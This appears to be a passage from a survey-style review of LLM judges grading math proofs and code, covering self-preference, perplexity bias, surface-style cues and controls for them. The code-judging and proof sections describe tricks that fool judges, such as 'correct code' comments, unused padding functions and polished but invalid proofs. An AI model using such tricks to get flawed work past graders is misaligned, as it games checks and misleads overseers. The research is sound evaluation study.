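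A test for self-preference has to account for judges that are lenient with every model and for models whose errors may get past every judge. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, does both. Six models judged the same set of wrong answers, which came from all six, without knowing which model had written each one. After a regression controlled for each judge's general leniency and for how readily judges accepted each model's errors, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still consistently higher when the judge had written it.

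A crude version of this correction is possible on OPS because every judge graded every author. The average FPR is 69.4% over the three cases where a judge graded its own work and 54.8% over the six where it graded another model's. Each judge and each author has the same weight in both averages, so a lenient judge or a plausible author can't easily produce the 14.6-percentage-point gap. Mistral accepts so much that its preferences could hardly show. Without Mistral as judge or author, the averages are 58.6% and 47.5%.

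Nearly all of that remaining gap comes from Qwen2, whose acceptance rate was 20.6 points higher for its own wrong solutions than for Llama 3.1's. If this were only because Qwen2's errors are harder to spot, Llama 3.1 should also have accepted them more often than its own, but it accepted them slightly less often. Qwen2's errors could still be harder to spot if Llama 3.1 favours its own work by just enough to cancel out the difference. In that case, Llama 3.1 has the self-preference, or both judges do. Under any of these explanations, at least one judge's verdicts depend partly on which model wrote the solution.

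Perplexity could account for most of the pattern, but only if Qwen2's solutions are about as predictable to Llama 3.1 as its own, and Mistral's are much less predictable to both models. That seems plausible, but the obvious check is the average perplexity for each pair of judge and author, which the paper's tables don't include.

### Perplexity in ten bins

Tian and colleagues instead tested perplexity across the whole benchmark. For each judge, they computed its perplexity on all 1,890 solutions and sorted the solutions into ten equal bins, from most to least predictable. They calculated the BI within each bin and fitted a straight line through the ten points.

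The line sloped downwards for all three judges (p < 0.05 for each), meaning that they were more lenient with solutions that were more predictable to them. Tian and colleagues call this "imbalanced evaluation preference", and it is the clearest case of low-perplexity bias reported for mathematics.

The BI was a good choice here because, unlike a plain acceptance rate, it measures errors on wrong and correct solutions separately. A different mix of the two therefore can't produce the slope by itself. At least one of the two error rates must change with perplexity, which makes perplexity a spurious cue by the definition given earlier.

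The slope doesn't show which of the two rates changes. The BI would fall in the same way if the judges accepted wrong solutions at a constant rate but rejected more correct ones as the wording became stranger. That would still be a bias, but it wouldn't mean that judges accept fluent errors more often. Both rates appear to change in the table, since Qwen2 accepted fewer of Mistral's wrong solutions and also rejected more of its correct ones. A separate regression for each rate would show whether they do.

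Each judge's correlation also rests on only ten points, so it has to be beyond about ±0.63 to reach p < 0.05. But sorting solutions into bins averages away most of the scatter. In a hypothetical case, a judge accepts 75% of the solutions in the most predictable bin, 73% in the next, and so on down to 57% in the last. With the actual bin size of 189 solutions, the correlation across the ten bins would typically be about −0.86, yet perplexity would explain only about 1.5% of the variation in individual verdicts. A significant slope shows that there is a trend, but it can make the effect on any single solution look much larger than it is.

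Mistral's slope is the most fragile of the three because Mistral rejected only 145 of the 1,890 solutions, an average of between 14 and 15 per bin. A small number of garbled solutions at the high-perplexity end could change the slope.

### Other ways to get the same slope

This analysis is observational, like the perplexity test on chat answers, so the slope could come from at least three other things that vary with perplexity.

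Some errors are harder to spot than others. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, most of them open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, grade each other's answers, including answers to 2,347 math problems. The judges accepted wrong solutions from strong models far more often than from weak ones. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is from the same model family as the judge, which may have widened the gap, but the pattern held for nearly all the judges.

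Zhou and colleagues explain this by the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make other surface errors. Strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. A consistent solution is probably also more predictable than one that contradicts itself. If so, the FPR would rise as perplexity fell even for a judge unaffected by perplexity.

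This explains only part of the OPS results. Subtle errors should affect verdicts on wrong solutions, but Llama 3.1 also rejected 165 of Mistral's correct solutions, about twice as many as Qwen2's (83). Zhou and colleagues found that the strength of the model that wrote a solution made only a mild difference to how often judges recognised a correct one. Something about Mistral's correct solutions made the other two judges more likely to reject them. It may have been high perplexity, but skipped steps, muddled explanations or faulty reasoning that the PRM missed would have the same effect.

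The second candidate is problem difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that judges rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder, while their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. The judges often worked out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems they got it wrong. In the hard group, the judge's reasoning contained a mistake of this kind for 39.1% of the wrongly rejected solutions. If solutions to hard problems also have higher perplexity, which seems likely, the FNR will be higher and the BI lower in the high-perplexity bins. This would produce the slope that Tian and colleagues found even if the judges did not react to perplexity.

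This objection applies to the regression, whose bins mix solutions to different problems, but not to the cross-judging table, where all three models solved the same problems. The table doesn't measure perplexity, though, so neither analysis measures perplexity while holding the problem fixed.

The third possible explanation is authorship. For Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, the high-perplexity bins may consist largely of Mistral's solutions. If so, the ten points would mostly repeat what the table already shows, that these two judges rated Mistral harshly, and any peculiarity of Mistral's writing could be the reason.

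The benchmark's data would allow better tests. Ranking the three solutions in each triple by perplexity would hold both the problem and the final answer fixed, and running the regression separately for each author would remove differences between authors. Another useful test would check whether Qwen2's verdicts follow Mistral's perplexity as closely as they follow Qwen2's own. If they do, the cause is probably something in the solutions rather than the judge's familiarity with them.

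### A wider test with reasoning models

No one seems to have repeated the OPS experiment with larger judges. The closest study is *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 37 open models and nine sets of problems, including grade-school and competition mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions.

In the part of their study about perplexity, Lu and colleagues used 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Six were newer models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, trained to reason at length. Each model judged the solutions of all the others. They then tested whether a judge accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled its own. Their main measure of resemblance compares numerical representations of the text. As a check, they also used the average log-likelihood per token that the judge assigned to the other model's solutions,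 which is log-perplexity with the sign reversed.

Some models write text that is predictable to every judge. Lu and colleagues mention Llama 3's short, conventional answers, which most judges rated more likely than DeepSeek's long chains of reasoning that often change direction. They therefore took the likelihood each judge gave a model's text and subtracted that model's average across all judges. The difference measures how predictable the model's text is to one judge compared with the others.

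Judges with higher remaining likelihoods had higher FPRs. The slope was +0.238 for the 24 pairs of models from the same family and +0.459 for the 108 pairs from different families. This agrees with Tian and colleagues' result and extends it to more models and subjects.

It also answers one of the objections to the OPS regression. After the subtraction, an author whose errors are hard for everyone to spot no longer has a higher likelihood on average, so such authors can't easily create the slope. Lenient judges still can, because Lu and colleagues made no matching adjustment for judges, and a model that assigns high probabilities to most text might also accept most solutions. *Verification Mirage* adjusted for both judges and authors, but its comparison was about authorship and did not involve perplexity.

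Each point in Lu and colleagues' analysis is an average over all the problem sets for one pair of models. The analysis therefore can't show whether a judge picks out the predictable solutions among those written by a single model, or what happens in mathematics alone.

The practical harm was clearer when the two models came from different families. Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the share of correct solutions among those the judge accepts, minus the share among all solutions. For pairs from different families, the gain fell as likelihood rose (a slope of −0.183). For pairs from the same family, it rose very slightly (+0.043), which doesn't fit the theory, although the gains for these pairs were already small.

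In both Qwen families, reasoning training made models worse at catching their own mistakes (their FPR on their own solutions was higher than the base models') but better at judging other families' solutions. A simpler explanation than perplexity, which may also play a part, is that these models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their outputs and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The mistakes that remain after such checks are the ones the model missed, so it will probably miss them again as a judge. A newer model can therefore accept far more of its own errors than of other models' errors, even if it doesn't rely on predictability at all.

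### Evidence from frontier models

Several 2026 studies of much larger judges show whether the self-preference that Tian and colleagues tried to explain still exists, but none measures a judge's own perplexity on math solutions.

Judges' preference for their own work can be very strong in programming. Pombal and colleagues asked judges whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. They divided each judge's false positive rate on its own code by its average rate on code from unrelated models. The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for the open model GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B, whose result was compatible with no preference. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A ratio of 20 is easier to reach when false positives on other models' code are very rare, and the errors left in GPT-5's own code may be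 the ones it can't detect.

Self-preference was far weaker in university mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs by five leading models, had experts score them from 0 to 1, and compared those scores with the scores of seven judges. After an adjustment for the experts' scores, judges rated proofs from their own model family at most 0.033 higher. General leniency was a much bigger problem. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5's scores were up to 0.18 too high on average. Unlike Tian and colleagues' models, these judges had detailed marking schemes, which may have left less room for self-preference.

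Roytburg and colleagues found that controlling for how well the judge could grade removed, on average, 98.76% of the self-preference measured on MATH500. The same problem may also affect the OPS results, since the wrong half of OPS consists entirely of problems that the judges themselves got wrong.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how strong judges handle unfamiliar mathematics. It compares 224 exam answers by high-school students to 14 problems with 224 answers to the same problems by language models posing as students. Experts marked both sets, and then four judges (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) marked them with the same scheme. All four were less accurate on the real students' answers. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the experts by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' answers and 12.8% of the models' answers. A second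 human marker, who checked 50 of the students' answers, never differed by that much.

The students' mistakes were also less predictable. Mao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read the erroneous passages and recorded the highest probability it gave to any token in the next step. The average was 0.11 for the students and 0.33 for the models. Ordinary perplexity gave the same ranking, and so did replacing Qwen3-8B with two other small models. None of these models was a judge, so the test shows that the students' reasoning is unusual for language models in general.

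The direction of the errors doesn't support the low-perplexity account, although this result appears to at first. A judge with a low-perplexity bias should be too strict with surprising solutions. Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off, and in most of them the typical fault was leniency. In 26 cases the main issue was how heavily to penalise an error, and the judge often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20 it let gaps in the logic pass. Only the remaining 18 involved unusual formatting or skipped steps that confused it. Unfamiliar solutions seem to make strong judges less accurate, but not more likely to reject.

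Mao and colleagues also rewrote 72 badly misjudged answers in a standard format while keeping the students' reasoning. The judge was still at least two points off on 88.9% of them. But the rewriting didn't make the text more predictable, since the probability measure fell from 0.11 to 0.06 when they rewrote the erroneous steps in the same way. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the judge would have marked the same reasoning in more predictable wording.

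## Wrong solutions that graders accept for their style

Unlike the OPS study, most experiments on grading mathematics did not measure perplexity. They show which wrong solutions judges accept, and which correct ones they reject, when the grade seems to depend on something other than the content. Of the studies below, only one, on word problems, computed the probability a model assigned to the solutions.

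### A smooth wrong solution and a clumsy correct one

The following pair is an illustration, not data from an experiment. Two positive numbers x and y add up to 1, and the task is to find the smallest possible value of 1/x + 4/y. One solution could come from a textbook:

> By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, 1/x + 4/y ≥ 2√(4/(xy)) = 4/√(xy). The same inequality gives √(xy) ≤ (x + y)/2 = 1/2, and therefore 4/√(xy) ≥ 8. Hence the minimum value is 8.

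The other is harder to read:

> y is 1 − x. Tried x = 1/2, get 10. x = 1/4 gives 9.33, x = 1/3 gives 9. So guess 9 and take it off: 1/x + 4/(1 − x) − 9. Put it all over x(1 − x), top is 1 − x + 4x − 9x + 9x², which is (3x − 1)². Bottom is positive. So never under 0, and it is 0 at x = 1/3. Answer 9.

The right answer is 9. The textbook-style solution uses the fact that the average of two positive numbers is never smaller than the square root of their product. It applies this correctly both times, so every inequality in it is true. The mistake is in the last sentence. The sum could reach 8 only if both inequalities were equalities for the same x. The first is an equality when 1/x = 4/y, which means x = 1/5, and the second when x = 1/2, so 8 is a lower bound that the sum never reaches.

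A grader who checks each line of the wrong solution finds no error until the final claim, and to catch that one has to do a check the solution left out. With the clumsy solution, the grader has to ignore the guessing. It doesn't matter how the solver found 9, because the algebra proves that the sum minus 9 is a square divided by a positive number. The grader needs to expand the numerator and confirm that x lies between 0 and 1.

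An answer key would be enough to grade this case correctly. But if the task were to prove that the sum is never below 8, the textbook-style text without its last sentence would be a correct proof. Its wording would be almost the same, and presumably so would its perplexity.

### Judges that side with the stronger solver

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had eight open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters solve problems and judge one another's solutions. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), AQUA-RAT (multiple choice) and MATH. For each pair of solutions, the judge decided whether both were correct, only the first, only the second, or neither. Every judge saw every pair in both orders. The study did not measure perplexity.

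The best judge overall, Llama 3.1 70B, was right in 90% of cases on GSM8K, 74% on AQUA-RAT and 61% on MATH. When both solutions were correct, the larger judges recognised this more than 95% of the time. They did worst when both were wrong.

Judging accuracy depended heavily on how good the solvers were. For each of four large judges, a linear model using only the problem-solving accuracy of the judge and the two solvers explained 85% to 93% of the variation in judging accuracy. Some of this dependence is almost automatic, because strong solvers produce more pairs in which both solutions are correct, and judges rarely misjudge those.

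When exactly one solution was correct, Stephan and colleagues found that the judges' accuracy was closely related to the difference in overall ability between the solver that was right and the one that was wrong (a squared correlation above 0.78). Accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the stronger solver was right, but was often below 20% when the weaker one was. The researchers concluded that judges favour stronger models even when those models' answers are wrong, and suggested that stronger models write more convincingly.

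A judge that ignored style could produce the same pattern. It might solve the problem itself and look for the solution that agrees with its own. A strong judge will often fail on a problem that a strong solver gets wrong, probably by making the same mistake. The weaker solver may also have reached some correct answers by luck, especially in multiple choice, and a judge could fairly reject those solutions for their reasoning.

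To test the role of style more directly, Stephan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict each verdict from surface features of the two solutions. Classifiers using sequences of parts of speech, such as noun-verb-noun, predicted 69% to 73% of verdicts, and those using weighted word counts predicted 71% to 76%. The researchers took this as a sign that judges decide largely independently of the solutions' reasoning.

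That conclusion goes too far. If half of all verdicts were "both correct", a classifier that always guessed this would score 50%. Word counts also reflect a solution's topic and numbers, so a classifier could learn which kinds of problem are hard. And if surface features partly predict which solutions are correct, they will also partly predict a perfect judge's verdicts. A stricter test would use only pairs with exactly one correct solution and check whether the features predict the verdict better than they predict which solution is correct.

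The preference for strong solvers does little harm when ranking models, because all the large judges picked more answers from the stronger model in every pairing. It matters more when picking the right answer to a particular problem. Compared with always using the better solver, using the answers chosen by Llama 3.1 70B raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 percentage points, and using those chosen by Qwen2.5 14B raised it by 0.9 points. On average, neither judge did better than a majority vote among the two solvers' answers and the judge's own answer.

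Differences in style between models can't explain every error. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, removed most of them by taking both answers from the same model. Their 350 pairs, 56 of them in mathematics, each contain a correct and a wrong answer by GPT-4o. As a judge, GPT-4o did only slightly better than random guessing. These were questions that GPT-4o itself got right on some attempts and wrong on others, so not knowing the answer may be explanation enough. (Two answers by one model can still differ in perplexity, which this study did not measure either.)

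### Correct solutions that look unusual

A bias toward low perplexity should also hurt correct solutions that take an unfamiliar approach. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask-Before-Detection*, looked for this in models that check solutions to word problems for errors. They call a checker's tendency to favour the conventional method and reject other valid ones "conformity bias".

In one example, a merchant can buy $5,000 of jewelry, expected to rise 2.5% in value, or $8,000 of gadgets, expected to rise 1.2%. The usual solution computes both profits, $125 and $96, and picks the larger. The alternative calculates that the gadgets would have to rise 1.56% to match the jewelry, which is more than expected, and reaches the same $125. GPT-4o accepted every step of the usual solution but marked the first two steps of the alternative as calculation errors, although both are correct.

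To test this on a larger scale, the researchers needed alternatives that were more than paraphrases:

1. GPT-4o condensed the standard solution of a GSM8K problem into a single arithmetic expression.
2. It rearranged the expression without changing its value, for example by factoring it.
3. It wrote a step-by-step solution that followed the new expression.
4. A graduate student chose the best of three such solutions for each problem.

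This gave 200 conventional and 200 alternative solutions. The researchers then made four faulty versions of each, using a different type of error each time, bringing the total to 2,000 solutions. They told the checkers in the prompt that a problem can have several valid solutions. To score a point on a faulty solution, a checker had to name both the wrong step and the type of error.

The evaluation covered ten models, five large and five small. Accuracy averaged about 7 percentage points lower on the alternative solutions, and only Llama 3.1 8B showed no drop.

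The 7-point gap in accuracy is not a false negative rate, because only one solution in five was correct. A checker that accepted every correct conventional solution and rejected every correct alternative would lose 20 points of accuracy from that alone. Wrongly rejected solutions could therefore explain the whole gap, but so could errors that were harder to locate or name in an unusual solution.

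Li and colleagues measured likelihood as negative log-perplexity. For the closed models, they used the average from the open ones. Alternative solutions were less likely than conventional ones. When they sorted all the solutions into four groups by likelihood, accuracy was clearly higher in the more likely groups. They concluded that conformity bias arises because models understand the alternative solutions less well.

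The result fits the low-perplexity account less well than it seems to. Four fifths of the solutions contained an error, and a judge biased towards low-perplexity text should miss more errors in predictable solutions. The higher accuracy in the groups of more likely solutions could still come from the correct ones, particularly if inserting an error made a solution less likely and so left more correct solutions in those groups. Separate results for correct and faulty solutions would show whether this happened. The figures fit a simpler explanation, that models check familiar reasoning better, at least as well as they fit a bias towards accepting it.

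The remedy, also called Ask-Before-Detection, gives the checker a reference solution that takes the same approach as the submitted one. The model first separates the facts in the problem from the question. It turns each step of the submitted solution into a question ("How many votes did candidate A get?"), answers these questions from the facts alone, and combines the answers into a reference. Then it grades the submission against that reference.

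| Checker | Conventional, plain prompt | Alternative, plain prompt | Conventional, with remedy | Alternative, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.9% | 43.4% | 67.1% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.0% | 52.7% | 72.5% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.2% | 55.6% | 76.0% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.3% | 37.2% | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.3% | 38.8% | 45.4% | 43.0% |

The remedy raised accuracy more reliably than it narrowed the gap. The gap fell from 9.6 points to 3.8 for Gemini, but only from 9.5 to 9.1 for GPT-4o. It grew in three of five cases among the small models. Asking GPT-4o for step-by-step reasoning, without any reference, narrowed its gap more, to 4.1 points.

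The choice of reference strongly affects grading accuracy. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o the conventional solution as its reference in every case, accuracy was 75.5% on conventional solutions and 53.3% on alternative ones. Accuracy on alternative solutions rose to 73.8% when the reference used the same approach as the solution being graded. A matching reference makes errors easy to find by comparison, but it also makes the submitted solution more predictable, and we can't tell from this result how much each effect contributed.

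### Programs with a misleading surface

Code allows a cleaner experiment because a researcher can change how a program looks without changing what it does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 correct and 200 wrong human-written programs in each of C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They removed the comments, made six kinds of superficial change, and asked models whether each program did its task. The table gives GPT-4o's error rates on Python, calculated from the accuracies in the study.

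| Change to the program | Wrong programs accepted (FPR) | Correct programs rejected (FNR) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| Comment: "correct code" | 49.0% | 7.8% |
| Comment: an expert wrote this | 39.2% | 15.4% |
| Comment: a beginner wrote this | 29.0% | 20.4% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 17.5% | 39.5% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 44.6% | 12.7% |
| One unused function added | 32.8% | 22.3% |

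Two words in a comment raised the false positive rate by 12 points. Llama 3.1 70B was affected even more, and its false positive rate on Python rose from 16.5% to 41.9%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Because the change doesn't alter what the programs do, most of these features are strictly spurious cues, and the experiment shows causation where the mathematics studies show correlation.

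Moon and colleagues found that replacing ordinary variable names with random strings made judges more willing to accept a program in 80% of the cases tested. They did not measure perplexity, but random names almost certainly make a program less predictable, at least where each name first appears, so the result counts against a simple preference for predictable text. The researchers suggest that judges take long names for a sign of sophistication. Scrambled names may also make a program harder to follow, so that judges accept it because they find no fault.

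Adding enough padding had a similar effect. With eight unused functions in each Python program, Gemini 2.0 Flash's false positive rate rose from 36.5% to 53.4%. A bias toward low perplexity would predict this, because adding ordinary code makes the faulty line count for less in the program's average surprise, but so would a preference for longer programs.

Asking the judge to write test cases before grading cut the average effect of the changes on wrong programs from 8.4 points to 4.1. It also lowered accuracy on the unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

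*FormalRewardBench* (2026) applies similar tricks to proofs written in a formal language, where software can check every step. Its methods for building wrong proofs include adding comments that defend the flawed reasoning as if it were sound and making the proofs long and sophisticated-looking. Most mathematical proofs, however, are written in ordinary prose, which no program can check directly.

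### Proofs without a final answer

When a judge grades a proof written in prose, it has no final answer to compare with its own. The error may be a single missing condition, like the equality check in the illustration above.

Gonzalez and colleagues measured how often judges passed university-level proofs that experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best of their seven judges, passed 38.0% of these proofs, DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6%, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Since experts failed about a third of all the proofs, roughly one in six of those that GPT-5.2 Pro passed was wrong. For Llama 4 Maverick it was more than one in four, hardly better than the one in three that would result from passing every proof.

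These rates depend on the experts' passing threshold. A proof needed a score of at least 0.9 to pass, and one with a single isolated mistake got 0.75, so some of the false positives are proofs with only one such mistake. The judges also had to give a score before writing any explanation, which may have made them more lenient, although models such as GPT-5.2 Pro can reason before they answer.

Two judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, but the correlations (0.17 and 0.16) each account for less than 3% of the variation in scores. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency. The study reports no perplexities.

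A low-perplexity bias would make judges more lenient toward predictable text, but the pattern across subjects is the opposite. Proofs in complex analysis tend to follow a recipe, so they should be more predictable than proofs in combinatorics, which often have to construct something new. Yet several judges were too lenient in combinatorics, and some were too strict in complex analysis. This may be because of differences in the quality of the proofs. When nearly all the proofs are good, a judge's mistakes almost always lower the scores, and when many are bad, most mistakes raise them. In complex analysis, the judges also wanted standard steps written out, while the experts accepted proofs that left them implicit.

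In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), experts scored 435 proofs for competition problems from 0 to 7, and models then scored the same proofs with different amounts of help. Given only the problem and the proof, o3 scored 0.92 points too high on average, GPT-5 1.03 and GPT-4o 2.61. Adding a reference solution and a marking scheme reduced the average bias to −0.01 for o3 and 0.30 for GPT-5, but GPT-4o still scored 1.82 points too high. Most of the excess went to bad proofs. Without help, o3 overrated proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7.

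Ma and colleagues also read 50 proofs on which their best grader, a panel of five o3 runs with both aids, had disagreed with the experts by two points or more. They describe three ways in which polished but invalid proofs won credit:

- Some had the layout of a complete proof, with the expected lemmas and final condition, around a central claim that was false.
- In others, the grader mistook a fatal gap for a minor omission. One proof by DeepSeek-R1 rested on the claim that a certain function is never negative, which simple counterexamples refute. The grader treated the claim as true but insufficiently justified.
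- A third group used impressive machinery without checking that it applied. Gemini 2.5 Pro built an elaborate argument about paths and never showed that the paths don't cross, which the proof required.

The grader also marked clumsy proofs too harshly. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with wrong equations, abandoned them and then gave a valid proof. The experts marked only the final argument, but the grader also penalised the false start heavily. Overall, 12.2% of the grader's scores were more than a point too low, and 10.8% were more than a point too high. With a good marking scheme, then, polish misleads the grader in particular cases but does not make it lenient on average.

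In the same study, all three judges overrated Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs. Even with a marking scheme, Gemini overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points and o3's not at all, which alone would suggest self-preference. But DeepSeek-R1 overrated Gemini's proofs almost as much as its own (0.96 points against 0.99), and o3 overrated Gemini's while marking its own too harshly. A perplexity specific to each judge would not by itself explain why Gemini's proofs looked better than they were to all three.

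In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) suspect that style also affects training. Reinforcement learning improved their judges' results on proofs but not their precision on problems with a final answer. They infer that current models often reward style or procedure over validity. This argument is indirect, because a skill learned on one kind of problem may not carry over to the other.

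Newer judges with a reference proof and a marking scheme still accept a fair number of bad proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) combined three cheap open models and passed a proof only if all three approved it. On 1,000 graded proofs, human graders had also accepted 85.5% of those that passed, which leaves about one in seven that they had not. This is a share of the accepted proofs, so the FPR could be higher or lower. In a smaller sample, two of the three cheap models agreed with the human verdicts about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

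Graders of research mathematics often have no reference proof. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a model attempted 200 conjectures in three rounds and proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. A fresh instance of the same model then reviewed each proposal with access to the full source paper. It approved 80% to 85% of the proposals from the first two rounds and all of those from the third. These high approval rates could mean that the solver was usually right, or that the reviewer accepted the same wrong arguments as the solver.

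## Wrong answers a judge prefers when it cannot solve the problem

A judge may accept a wrong solution simply because it can't solve the problem itself. If so, the solution's wording matters little, and any other model's error would mislead the judge about as easily as its own.

A judge's failure to solve a problem is hard to separate from self-preference as an explanation for its wrong votes, because its own wrong answers all come from problems it failed to solve. If it often votes for those answers, it may be favouring its own work or grading badly on hard problems. Low-perplexity bias is also hard to separate from self-preference, since a model usually assigns low perplexity to its own mistakes.

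### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, used questions with checkable answers from MATH500, MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and named a winner or a tie without reasoning first. Opposite verdicts in the two orders counted as a tie.

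The researchers then took the pairs with exactly one correct answer and defined two kinds of self-preference:

- Self-preference is legitimate when the judge picks its own answer and that answer is correct. The measure is the legitimate share of all the times the judge picked itself.
- Self-preference is harmful when the judge picks its own answer although only the other one is correct. The measure is how often this happens among the pairs where the judge was wrong and the other model right.

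Both measures can be high for the same judge. Suppose a strong model alone gets the right answer on 200 problems, and its rival alone gets the right answer on 5. As judge, the strong model picks its own answer on 195 of the 200 and on 4 of the 5. Then 195 of the 199 times it prefers its own answer (98%) are legitimate, but its harmful rate is 4 out of 5 (80%).

On MATH500, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to another model's, it was right 97.3% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time.

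The 86% probably overstates the problem, because it is an average that weights all seven comparison models equally, however few cases each supplied. The rate was 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small, which were probably the strongest solvers and so supplied most of the cases. It was 100% against each of the other five. One of those, Phi-3.5, seems to have supplied no cases, because the study also counts every self-preference in that pairing as legitimate. The rate over all cases pooled would probably be well below 86%.

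Across the 11 judges, better solvers also tended to be better judges, with correlations of 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. This fits the idea that judges fail where they can't solve the problem, but part of the correlation comes from the test's design. Every pair contained the judge's own answer, so even a judge that always picked its own answer would score higher if it were better at solving.

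Harmful self-preference also tended to be higher in stronger models, at least on MATH500 and MMLU. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. It could also be a selection effect, because a strong model fails only on problems that are very hard or contain a trap, and those are the hardest to judge. But strength can't fully explain the harmful rate, since Llama 3.3 70B, about the same size as Qwen2.5-72B, had a rate of only 34%.

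### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

To find out whether a judge favours its own wrong answers, one needs to know how it treats other models' wrong answers to the same problems. Roytburg and colleagues added this control in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It works as follows:

1. Take a problem that the judge J got wrong and another model R got right. Record the probability that J votes for its own answer over R's.
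2. Find a third model K that also got the problem wrong. Put K's answer in place of J's, and record J's vote against the same answer by R.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first.

surplus = P(J votes for J's wrong answer over R's) − P(J votes for K's wrong answer over R's)

The probabilities are averages over both orders of presentation. If several other models got the problem wrong, the second term averages over all of them. Averaging the surplus over many problems gives the judge's self-preference after the control.

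Take the earlier problem of minimising 1/x + 4/y, where the right answer is 9, and suppose the judge had answered 8. It votes for its own solution over a correct one with probability 0.70. For two other models' wrong solutions, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.58, an average of 0.60. The surplus is 0.10. Without the control, the whole 0.70 would have counted as harmful self-preference, although 0.60 of it appears whoever wrote the wrong solution. (These votes are invented.)

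Roytburg and colleagues re-ran the experiments of four earlier papers, including one by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, making 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings lost their statistical significance. On MATH500, the measured self-preference fell by an average of 98.76%, as mentioned earlier. The table gives the MATH500 results for seven of the 11 judges. The middle column is the first column minus the surplus.

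| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for other models' wrong answers | Surplus (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7% | 40.3% | +9.4 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.7% | 38.5% | −2.8 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 49.1% | 36.7% | +12.4 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
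| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7% | 41.3% | +1.4 | 99 |

The large percentage falls are less significant than they seem, because the control mostly removed ordinary grading errors that the older measure had counted as self-preference. A judge that chose at random would vote for its own wrong answer 50% of the time, and the control would reduce that to zero. Even before the control, ten of the 11 judges voted for their own wrong answers less than half the time on MATH500, so on average they leaned towards the right answer.

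The 98.76% is also an average of judges with opposite results. Seven of the 11 voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models' wrong answers. This counts as a fall of more than 100%, which offsets the judges that still favoured themselves.

Qwen2.5-72B is the clearest exception. It voted for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, and a surplus of 20.0 points remained after the control. This surplus is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), even with 11 judges tested, but it rests on only 20 cases. Qwen2.5-32B also had a significant surplus, though the evidence is weaker. Self-preference survived the control more often on MMLU, where seven of the 11 judges had a significant surplus. The largest was 23.3 points, for Llama 3.3 70B.

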